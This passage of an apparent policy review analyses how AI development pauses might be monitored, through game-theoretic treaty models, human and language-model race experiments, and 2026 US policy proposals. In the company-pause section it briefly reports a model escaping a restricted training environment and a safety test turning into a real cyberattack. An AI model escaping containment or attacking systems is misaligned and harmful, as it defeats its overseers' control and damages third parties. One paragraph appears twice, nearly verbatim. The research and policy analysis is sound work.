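Shared safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, over a three-year pause and the development that follows. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspectors, so the agreement can survive with a catch-up time of 5.4 months. The extra inspections add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27 per cent.

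The treaty could also limit new chips. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a limit would slow the shrinking and a complete freeze on new chips would stop it. However, better algorithms could have the same effect as more chips, and Gan's modeled pause leaves out any algorithmic progress that researchers make during it.

Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control. In Gan's formulas, a bigger prize does not always weaken an agreement. In the next table, only the value of control changes.

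| Value of control | Cooperation | Breakout | Race | Chance of detection needed | Shortest workable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 50% | 8.9 months |
| 40 | 18.7 | 32.0 | 11.8 | 66% | 4.2 months |

Doubling the prize makes cheating more tempting, and the agreement fails at about month 11. With a prize ten times as large, the countries can manage with a much shorter window, because a race might end in a catastrophe that destroys the prize, and they will pay far more to avoid that. This reversal assumes that inspectors cost the same however much is at stake, and that a cheater who is caught still gets half the control. If a short head start decided the race, a cheater who was caught would keep more than half.

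The level of danger is equally uncertain. The game uses a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, but in Gan's simulation two racing countries face 80 per cent. If governments believed the higher figure, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Safety research during the pause would make a race more survivable, and the threat would become credible after about six months. The agreement would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent instead of the scenario's 75 per cent, the threat would be credible from the first day, but cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

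### If only finishing first is decisive

Gan's clock is based on the assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage when it passes the leader's frozen capability, perhaps because it can use its temporary lead at once. If the advantage instead goes to whoever reaches the end of the period first, a breakout by the follower is much less dangerous. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and nobody notices for three years, it overtakes the frozen leader after 12 months. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts at month 36 with three years' worth of new chips and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

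That reassurance does not hold for a pause as long as Plan A's. Under Gan's growth equations, the follower finishes at about month 48, a year before a leader that had waited five years would restart. To win, the leader has to resume before about month 46.

The leader might also be the one to cheat. At the start of the pause, it needs 18 months of full-speed work to finish, but only 8.3 months by month 18.9 and 6.5 by month 24. If finishing first is all that matters, the pause depends on the follower having enough time to catch the leader, and that time becomes too short at month 22.8. This delays the deadline by a few months but doesn't remove it.

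The same arithmetic shows how fast development would go if both countries simply raced when the pause ended.

| Length of the pause, months | Time from restart to finish, months | Delay compared with no pause, months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 18.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

An agreement that collapsed at month 18.9 would gain only about nine months, and the race afterwards would take less than half as long as without a pause. The last row assumes that computing power grows a thousandfold over five years, which is probably far too much, but slower growth would change the size of the effect without reversing it.

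Even so, the pause could help a great deal if the countries used it for safety research. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent, although development is much faster afterwards. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country carries on at its own risk, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. Plan A tries to avoid a sprint when development restarts by having companies in several countries scale up slowly together, so the monitoring would have to continue after the pause.

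### How far behind China is

The real lag is close to Gan's six months. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half. An American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that curbs on chip rental and distillation could widen the lag to nine months.

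Most of these estimates compare released models. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to the American lead, because American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models.

Gan's follower looks too weak by comparison, though. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of the gap. In Gan's model, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power does its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed. The follower in the main example works at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to less than a fiftieth of the leader's computing power.

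Gan also tries a follower whose research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, which is much closer to ChinaTalk's account. This follower needs only 9.1 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the agreement fails after eight months instead of almost 19. The comparison is rough, since Chinese and American companies may devote different shares of their chips to research, and a lag of eight or nine months would make the agreement last longer. But it suggests that the main example overstates how long the agreement would hold.

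Chips matter because the progress a rival can make without copying doesn't slow as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, a six-month lag would give the leader 4.4 months to respond. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable and getting no clear answer. In Gan's model, if the follower copied nothing, an agreement could start only with a lead of at least 11.6 months over a rival with equal computing power, 7.3 months over one with half as much and 4.9 months over one with a quarter.

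ChinaTalk also argues that American companies could hold finished models back for safety testing without losing their lead. Suppose copying is worth six months of progress to China and American companies delay each release by six more months. Chinese developers would then learn from material that is six months older, so the true gap may stay the same or widen. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to only 13.5.

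It is hard to say how much delay or secrecy would reduce copying. Anthropic found early signs that its new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But users can still see the steps a coding agent takes, and Chinese developers can train on those steps and check the resulting code by running it. Release delays don't slow development inside American companies, so ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing.

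Plan A would do the opposite by opening research to both sides. That would make cheating easier to notice but also make copying easier. In the simple version of Gan's formula, doubling the rate of copying from the same starting gap cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Openness would have to improve detection enough to make up for the shorter catch-up time.

### Throttling as a bargaining threat

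A lead large enough to make the United States feel safe may make an agreement unattractive to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development if there is no mutual deal.

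Gan's model supports the first part of this argument. In its main example, the two countries share control of advanced AI equally. If the leader's share rises to 55 per cent, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it fails before the end of month three. The country with the smaller share gains less from restraint, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. If the follower gets 55 per cent instead, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

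A threat of throttling makes the alternative to a deal worse for China. If the threat lowers a race's value to China from 1.0 to 0.7, the chance of detection needed to deter a Chinese breakout falls from 32 to 28 per cent, and the agreement lasts until about month 23. The threat could also help to enforce a deal, since a Chinese programme caught cheating would have to race with fewer chips. It does not deter the United States from cheating.

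American control over advanced chips is the obvious way to carry out such a threat. In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and required licences for chip exports to five more countries. But GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Trump backed down from a trade war in 2025 after China retaliated effectively, and that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. A threat won't keep China in an agreement for five years if carrying it out would badly hurt the United States, or if China will soon make enough of its own chips to withstand it.

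Throttling is also useful as a bargaining tool only if the United States would stop it in return for a deal, because restrictions that stay in place whatever China does give China no reason to agree to a pause. But lifting them would give China more chips, so the time it needs to catch up would fall faster during the pause.

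## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The firms and governments in these models always work out their best reply. People who play similar games for money often don't, so experiments can show whether monitoring affects real players as the models predict.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment closest to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an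 unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this setback was the share of the winner's rounds that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser ran no such risk. Over the expected nine rounds, players who never changed their approach would earn these averages:

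| A player's choice and its rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the groups with a 60 or 90 per cent risk, a pair that always developed safely would earn far more than a pair that never did. Participants in both groups still chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent risk group. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent, but found no difference.

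One reason may be that a tiny lead won the whole prize. Against a rival that always developed safely, a player could win by half a step with a single unsafe round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that one round carried a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

After each round, players saw both companies' latest choices, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who had just chosen safely and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafely, that chance rose to about 65 per cent if the rival had just been unsafe.

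Being a full step behind raised the likelihood of taking a risk to about 57 per cent, but only when both companies had just developed safely. When both had just been unsafe, the leader was estimated to be slightly more likely to take another risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their original predictions. In the regression they had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's move and of position both narrowly missed statistical significance. Falling behind may well encourage risk-taking, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

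Earlier research makes the effect plausible. In tournament experiments, people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner gets more of the prize. Few researchers have studied such choices in a repeated technology race, though Daniel Zizzo ran a patent-race experiment in 2002 in which players were uncertain about the technology.

The two patterns have different implications for monitoring. Players are more likely to develop safely when they see a rival do the same, which means evidence of compliance could slow a race. But they may speed up if they see that they have fallen behind, so revealing a rival's progress could make the race faster. Inspectors who reported only whether a rival was keeping to a limit might slow the race without causing much of this speeding up. The experiment can't confirm this, because every participant saw everything and there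 was no comparison group without the information.

The experiment also can't show whether monitoring delays the finish. Unsafe development put a company ahead but did not end the race sooner, because chance alone decided the number of rounds. The chance of ending stayed at 20 per cent, so players could not tell when the finish was near and had no particular moment for a last sprint. Unsafe play averaged 56 per cent over the first five rounds and 58 per cent from the second round to the end, so any increase in later rounds was probably modest.

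### Seven language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, unsafe development made up 17 per cent of choices for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent.

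Several of the models also reacted to the risk of a setback very differently from people. These are the shares of unsafe choices at each maximum risk:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

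Claude Opus 5 was even more extreme. It was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when the maximum was 90 per cent.

Pham and colleagues use "extreme policies" to mean that a model plays nearly every race in the same way, whereas people vary. They sorted the human participants into four styles of play. About 39 per cent were cautious starters and 50 per cent were aggressive starters who tended to copy their rival. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter in 99 per cent of its races. The Gemini models were aggressive starters in 77 to 83 per cent of theirs and almost never cautious starters.

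GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on what its rival did. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice from five facts about the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Monitoring that showed a rival's behaviour would therefore probably influence some models much more than others.

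Position in the race had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was in the lead. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-taker, the order reversed, and it was unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when in the lead. This may be because companies that had already taken many risks were ahead because of them. The same problem complicates the human data, since nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind.

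Changing the description of the company's executive in the instructions from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the language models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. Language models are a cheap way to try out an experimental design, but these results give little reason to use them in place of people in a test of monitoring.

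### When players know which round is last

Unlike the AI races, older experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma had a known last round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), people played games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Players knew the number of rounds and saw their partner's choice after each round, so monitoring was perfect.

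Each player got 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected (took the selfish option, the equivalent of racing). In the low-temptation version, a player who defected alone got 63 and the partner got 22. In the high-temptation version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

Whether cooperation is the better start depends on how much a player trusts the partner. Suppose that a partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. In the eight-round game with low temptation, a player whose partner is willing to cooperate earns 408 points by cooperating throughout and 336 by always defecting, a difference of 72. If the partner always defects, cooperating in the first round earns 17 points less than defecting from the start. Cooperation is therefore the better start if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is above 17/(72 + 17), or 19 per cent. The table compares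 this threshold with what players did after 15 or more games.

| Game | Trust needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, low temptation | 19% | 88% | 3% |
| Eight rounds, high temptation | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Four rounds, low temptation | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Four rounds, high temptation | 100% | 20% | 3% |

The laboratory game produced final-stage racing. Players often held back at the start when the game was long and the temptation small, but they almost never did in the last round of any version, even though they could see everything.

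Backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate in any round. Players moved slowly towards that outcome. In the first version in the table, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. In Embrey and colleagues' much longer simulations, more than 80 per cent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round after 1,000 games.

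States will not be able to practise racing to AGI 30 times, so beginners may be a better guide to how they would behave. Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed five earlier experiments. In the participants' first games, between 10 and 37 per cent cooperated in the last round, depending on the experiment and the payoffs. Beginners defected less often than experienced players, but most still defected in the last round.

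### How quickly a player sees the rival's move

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) provides the best laboratory evidence on detection lag. Pairs of students played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with the remaining time shown on the screen. In the first version, they could see each other's choice and change their own at any moment. In the second, they learned the other's choice only at the end of each of eight equal periods, and in the third, only when the game ended. The median pair cooperated 89 per cent of the time in the first version, 25 per cent in the second and not at all in the third.

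Friedman and Oprea then varied the lag more finely. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 10 and the payoff for a player who cooperates alone at zero. If x is the payoff for defecting alone, y the payoff when both defect and τ the lag as a share of the whole game, their theory predicts that

share of time spent cooperating = 1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y).

With x at 18 and y at 4, the formula gives these values:

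| Players see each other's choice every | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 93% |
| 2 seconds | 86% |
| 4 seconds | 72% |
| 7.5 seconds | 47% |
| 15 seconds | 0% |

The students' median rates followed these predictions closely. When they had to wait 15 or 30 seconds, cooperation never got started.

Faster detection also made the final stage shorter. In the version with continuous observation, the median pair was cooperating within five seconds and continued until the last few seconds. Overall cooperation fell below 50 per cent only when one second remained. Before that, a player gained almost nothing by defecting, because the other player typically responded within about 0.6 seconds.

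Good monitoring also made cooperation depend less on the payoffs. With continuous observation, cooperation stayed between 81 and 93 per cent whether the temptation to cheat was large or small, while with eight periods it ranged from zero to 75 per cent. This suggests that a slow monitoring system might work for rivals with little to gain from cheating and fail completely for those with more to gain.

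These results probably make monitoring look more effective than it would be in a race to AGI. The students earned points continuously, so defecting in the last second gained them very little. If the whole prize had gone to whoever was ahead at the end, that second could have been worth more than the other 59 combined. Students who saw each other's choices sooner could also respond sooner, so Friedman and Oprea did not separate the effect of faster detection from that of faster response. A government might detect a breakout quickly and still need months to respond.

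Knowing when a game will end may do less harm than theory suggests. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games that lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds with games that ended at random, with 48 people in each of the four groups. Players found it easier to achieve and sustain cooperation if they knew when the game would end. They still defected at the end, but learned with experience to wait longer. In the earlier calculations on AGI, players who could predict the finish showed no restraint from the beginning. The players in this experiment behaved quite differently, though they too could respond almost at once and had no final prize to win.

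Fast reactions may also help less when there are more rivals. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* describes groups of four who decided how much to contribute to a common pot, either continuously for ten minutes or at ten fixed moments. Continuous decisions made less difference than in simpler games, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. Several companies in a race might have the same trouble.

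Monitoring can be inaccurate as well as slow. In 2009, Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette studied noisy information in repeated games with no fixed last round. Friedman and Oprea report that cooperation reached at most 85 per cent, when each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Because such games have no finish line, they cannot show how rivals would react to a false alarm just before the end.

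### An experiment with a finish line

None of these studies combines a winner-takes-all prize, a visible finish and different levels of monitoring. An experiment that did so could keep the two speeds from the AI race but give the prize to the first company to complete 20 steps. Faster development would end the race sooner, but each unsafe round would raise the chance of a disaster in which both players lose everything.

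The researchers would randomly assign pairs of players to four kinds of monitoring. Some players would learn nothing about their rival, some would see its last choice immediately, some would see it three rounds late, and some would see only its total progress. Half the pairs in each group would know that the finish was at step 20, and the other half would know only that it was between steps 15 and 25.

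The main measurements would be how many rounds the race lasted and how much unsafe development took place in its last five steps. Two companies would finish in round 14 if they raced from the start, in round 20 if they held back throughout, and in round 19 if they held back for 15 steps and then raced. Racing only in the final stage would therefore preserve five of the six rounds of delay, but all the risk would fall in the last four rounds. If pairs who could see each other's progress finished sooner than pairs who could not, seeing that progress would have sped up the race.

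If players vary as much as they did in the July experiment, about 90 pairs in each of the eight groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference in unsafe play. That means 1,440 people, about four times as many as finished the July experiment. Paying them at the same rates would cost at most about £10,000. The researchers could then repeat the most informative versions with officials or company staff and a larger prize, to see whether people closer to the real decisions behave in the same way.

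## Audits, waiting periods and speed limits in United States policy

In early December 2026, no US federal law limited how fast a company could develop AI. Six companies had signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls, Anthropic was testing a short waiting period on itself, and members of Congress had proposed stricter rules. Some of these measures would delay development, some would delay only the release of finished models, and some would delay neither.

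### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

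The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

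An audit can still cause delay if a company has to stop work to fix what the auditor finds. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals may never learn whether a company has slowed down. A company willing to slow down only if its rivals do needs that information, which it can't get from a report that goes only to a rival's own board.

### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

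Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
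- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
- The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match.

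Only the waiting period sets a minimum delay. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting period applies to every improvement from January 2027 onward. Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

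The evaluators would not cause any delay by themselves, but the waiting period would be hard to enforce without them, because outsiders can't see whether a company's researchers are using a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

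The power to block training could cause a much longer delay, depending on how often the government used it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests none himself. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

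Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

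Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing directly, though repairs after an audit may take time |
| Evaluators inside companies | Proposed as law; two companies have promised access | Nothing directly |
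| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed; Anthropic is testing 14 days | Use of a new model to improve later models |
| Power to block training | Proposed | Any run the government judges too dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Any model the government judges too dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Release, until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Growth in capabilities, if the government limits it |

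### Why an audit leaves the race as fast as before

Gan's model of three laboratories shows how these measures might affect the incentive to race. During the final climb to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. With Gan's numbers,

months to finish = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / research share)].

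The climb takes 18 months at a research share of 50 per cent. Halving the share adds only about four months, because computing power keeps doubling every six months.

For a racing laboratory, finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning the commercial prize account for the other 2.5. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that slows alone reduces only its own third of the danger. It accepts another month of delay only if that raises everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 2.75 per cent of its current level.

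Under a common rule, all three laboratories slow together and their odds of winning don't change. Each laboratory loses only 0.25 per cent from a month of delay, and the delay reduces the danger from all three. The laboratories would therefore accept far more delay together than any would choose alone.

| Arrangement | Share spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
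|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 | 54% |
| One holds back and two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and 20 | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

An audit doesn't change what a laboratory gains by finishing a month earlier. If audits pushed every laboratory to spend more on safety, the danger would fall. Another month of delay would then remove less danger, so the laboratories would speed up. In the second row of the table, they finish about two months sooner than before. They also leave no computing power for customers, which real companies could hardly afford. Gan omits income from customers during the climb and so probably exaggerates this response.

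Gan also models only how audits affect safety work, not how orders to stop could delay development. OpenAI's own safety controls show that such delays can happen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security in OpenAI's research environments significantly delayed frontier research. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff should pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The accord could slow companies in this way, even though it would not make them want to slow down.

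### The last three months

Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the second half of the climb, measured by capability rather than time. Racing laboratories pass through this half in the last three months of an 18-month climb, so each of those months is about 15 times as dangerous as each earlier month. METR's examination of Anthropic's data took about 11 weeks, so a similar audit that began at the halfway point would finish when the race was almost over. If the SAFE AI Act became law on the day the climb began, most of its measures would take effect on the day the climb ended.

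Even the common rule does little to lengthen this final stretch. In Gan's formulas, laboratories under the rule take about 64 months to reach the halfway point and then less than five months to finish, since they have far more computing power by then. The rule reduces the danger because safety research accumulates during the long first half. If researchers learned nothing about safety during the delay, Gan's laboratories would not slow down at all, even if they acted together. The benefit of an early delay therefore depends on whether research on weaker models helps make much stronger ones safe.

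The common rule would also need extremely good monitoring. If two laboratories kept to a research share of 0.06 per cent while the third secretly used 1 per cent, the third would finish about 23 months before the others and have roughly a three in four chance of winning the prize. An inspector would have to find that 1 per cent among the computing power the laboratory used to serve its customers.

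The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption. If it were 25 per cent, the common rule would still lengthen the climb to about 48 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Gan also has each laboratory choose one research share for the whole climb, so the model cannot show whether laboratories would restrain themselves early and then race at the end.

### When one company holds back

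In the third row of the table, one laboratory cuts its research to almost nothing. It then takes 69 months to finish, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent. Its rivals finish in 20 months instead of 18, because each already has almost an even chance of winning, so another month's lead adds a little less to its expected payoff. This reduces the danger by only 27 per cent as much as a common rule would.

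Some companies held back in 2026, but none held back this much. In July, a safety test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI then found that its coming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In August, it paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it ran smaller experiments and collected evidence that its safeguards worked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

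OpenAI paused again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September.

OpenAI's main rivals kept going. Anthropic finished training its internal Models 3 and 4 around the same time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Rivals were more willing to endorse restraint in general. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

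OpenAI was also under commercial pressure when it first paused. Its quarterly revenue had grown by 18 per cent to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 刘 also notes that outsiders could hardly tell a pause for safety from an excuse for a training run that was going badly.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January to improve security and alignment, and it will postpone it further if the improvements are not good enough by then. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continued. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier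 model can help improve its successors.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because a company that starts a run late may lose sales and prestige while its researchers keep finding improvements that the run can use. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by four weeks.

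### What publication would change

If all findings were published immediately, Gan's laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In Gan's main example, competition for the prize does more to cause the race than the shared danger does. If the prize went to a random laboratory but each still had its own frontier, the climb would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent.

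The contest for the prize contributes more to the race than the shared danger does, at least in Gan's main example. If the prize went to a randomly chosen laboratory but each laboratory still had its own frontier, the climb would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent.

Complete and immediate publication is a demanding condition. If a laboratory published its findings three months late, it could keep a three-month lead, which in Gan's contest would raise its odds of beating each rival by about a quarter. Keeping any research secret would restore more of the incentive to race. None of the American measures would require laboratories to publish everything immediately. An evaluator inside a company normally has to protect the company's secrets, and reporting how much the company spends on safety would not let rivals use its discoveries.

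### Delaying a release

OpenAI's August pause slowed some development, but according to 刘, Altman said that new models were still due soon and that the pause would affect later ones. A rule on releases, by contrast, can delay products while development continues inside the company.

The federal government had already moved towards earlier access to unreleased models. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give agencies access to advanced models for a month before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This may give the government time to prepare for a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop the company from training a better one during that month. Companies could do the same while waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act, unless the regulator also blocked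 internal work.

A fixed wait before release might also make companies rush. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint, models two firms whose products get better and safer with more development. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release too early. Qi then requires firms to wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it, and they can't improve the model during the wait.

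Suppose the first firm gets 60 per cent of the market, each month of development closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to perfect quality, and firms discount the future by 1 per cent a month. In Qi's formulas, competition brings the release forward to about month 7.2, when the model has reached 51 per cent of its possible quality. A firm without rivals would wait until month 24. Qi claims that a two-month wait between announcement and release would make firms announce at month 5.2. The release would still come at month 7.2, but quality would be only 40 per cent because firms would now rush to announce.

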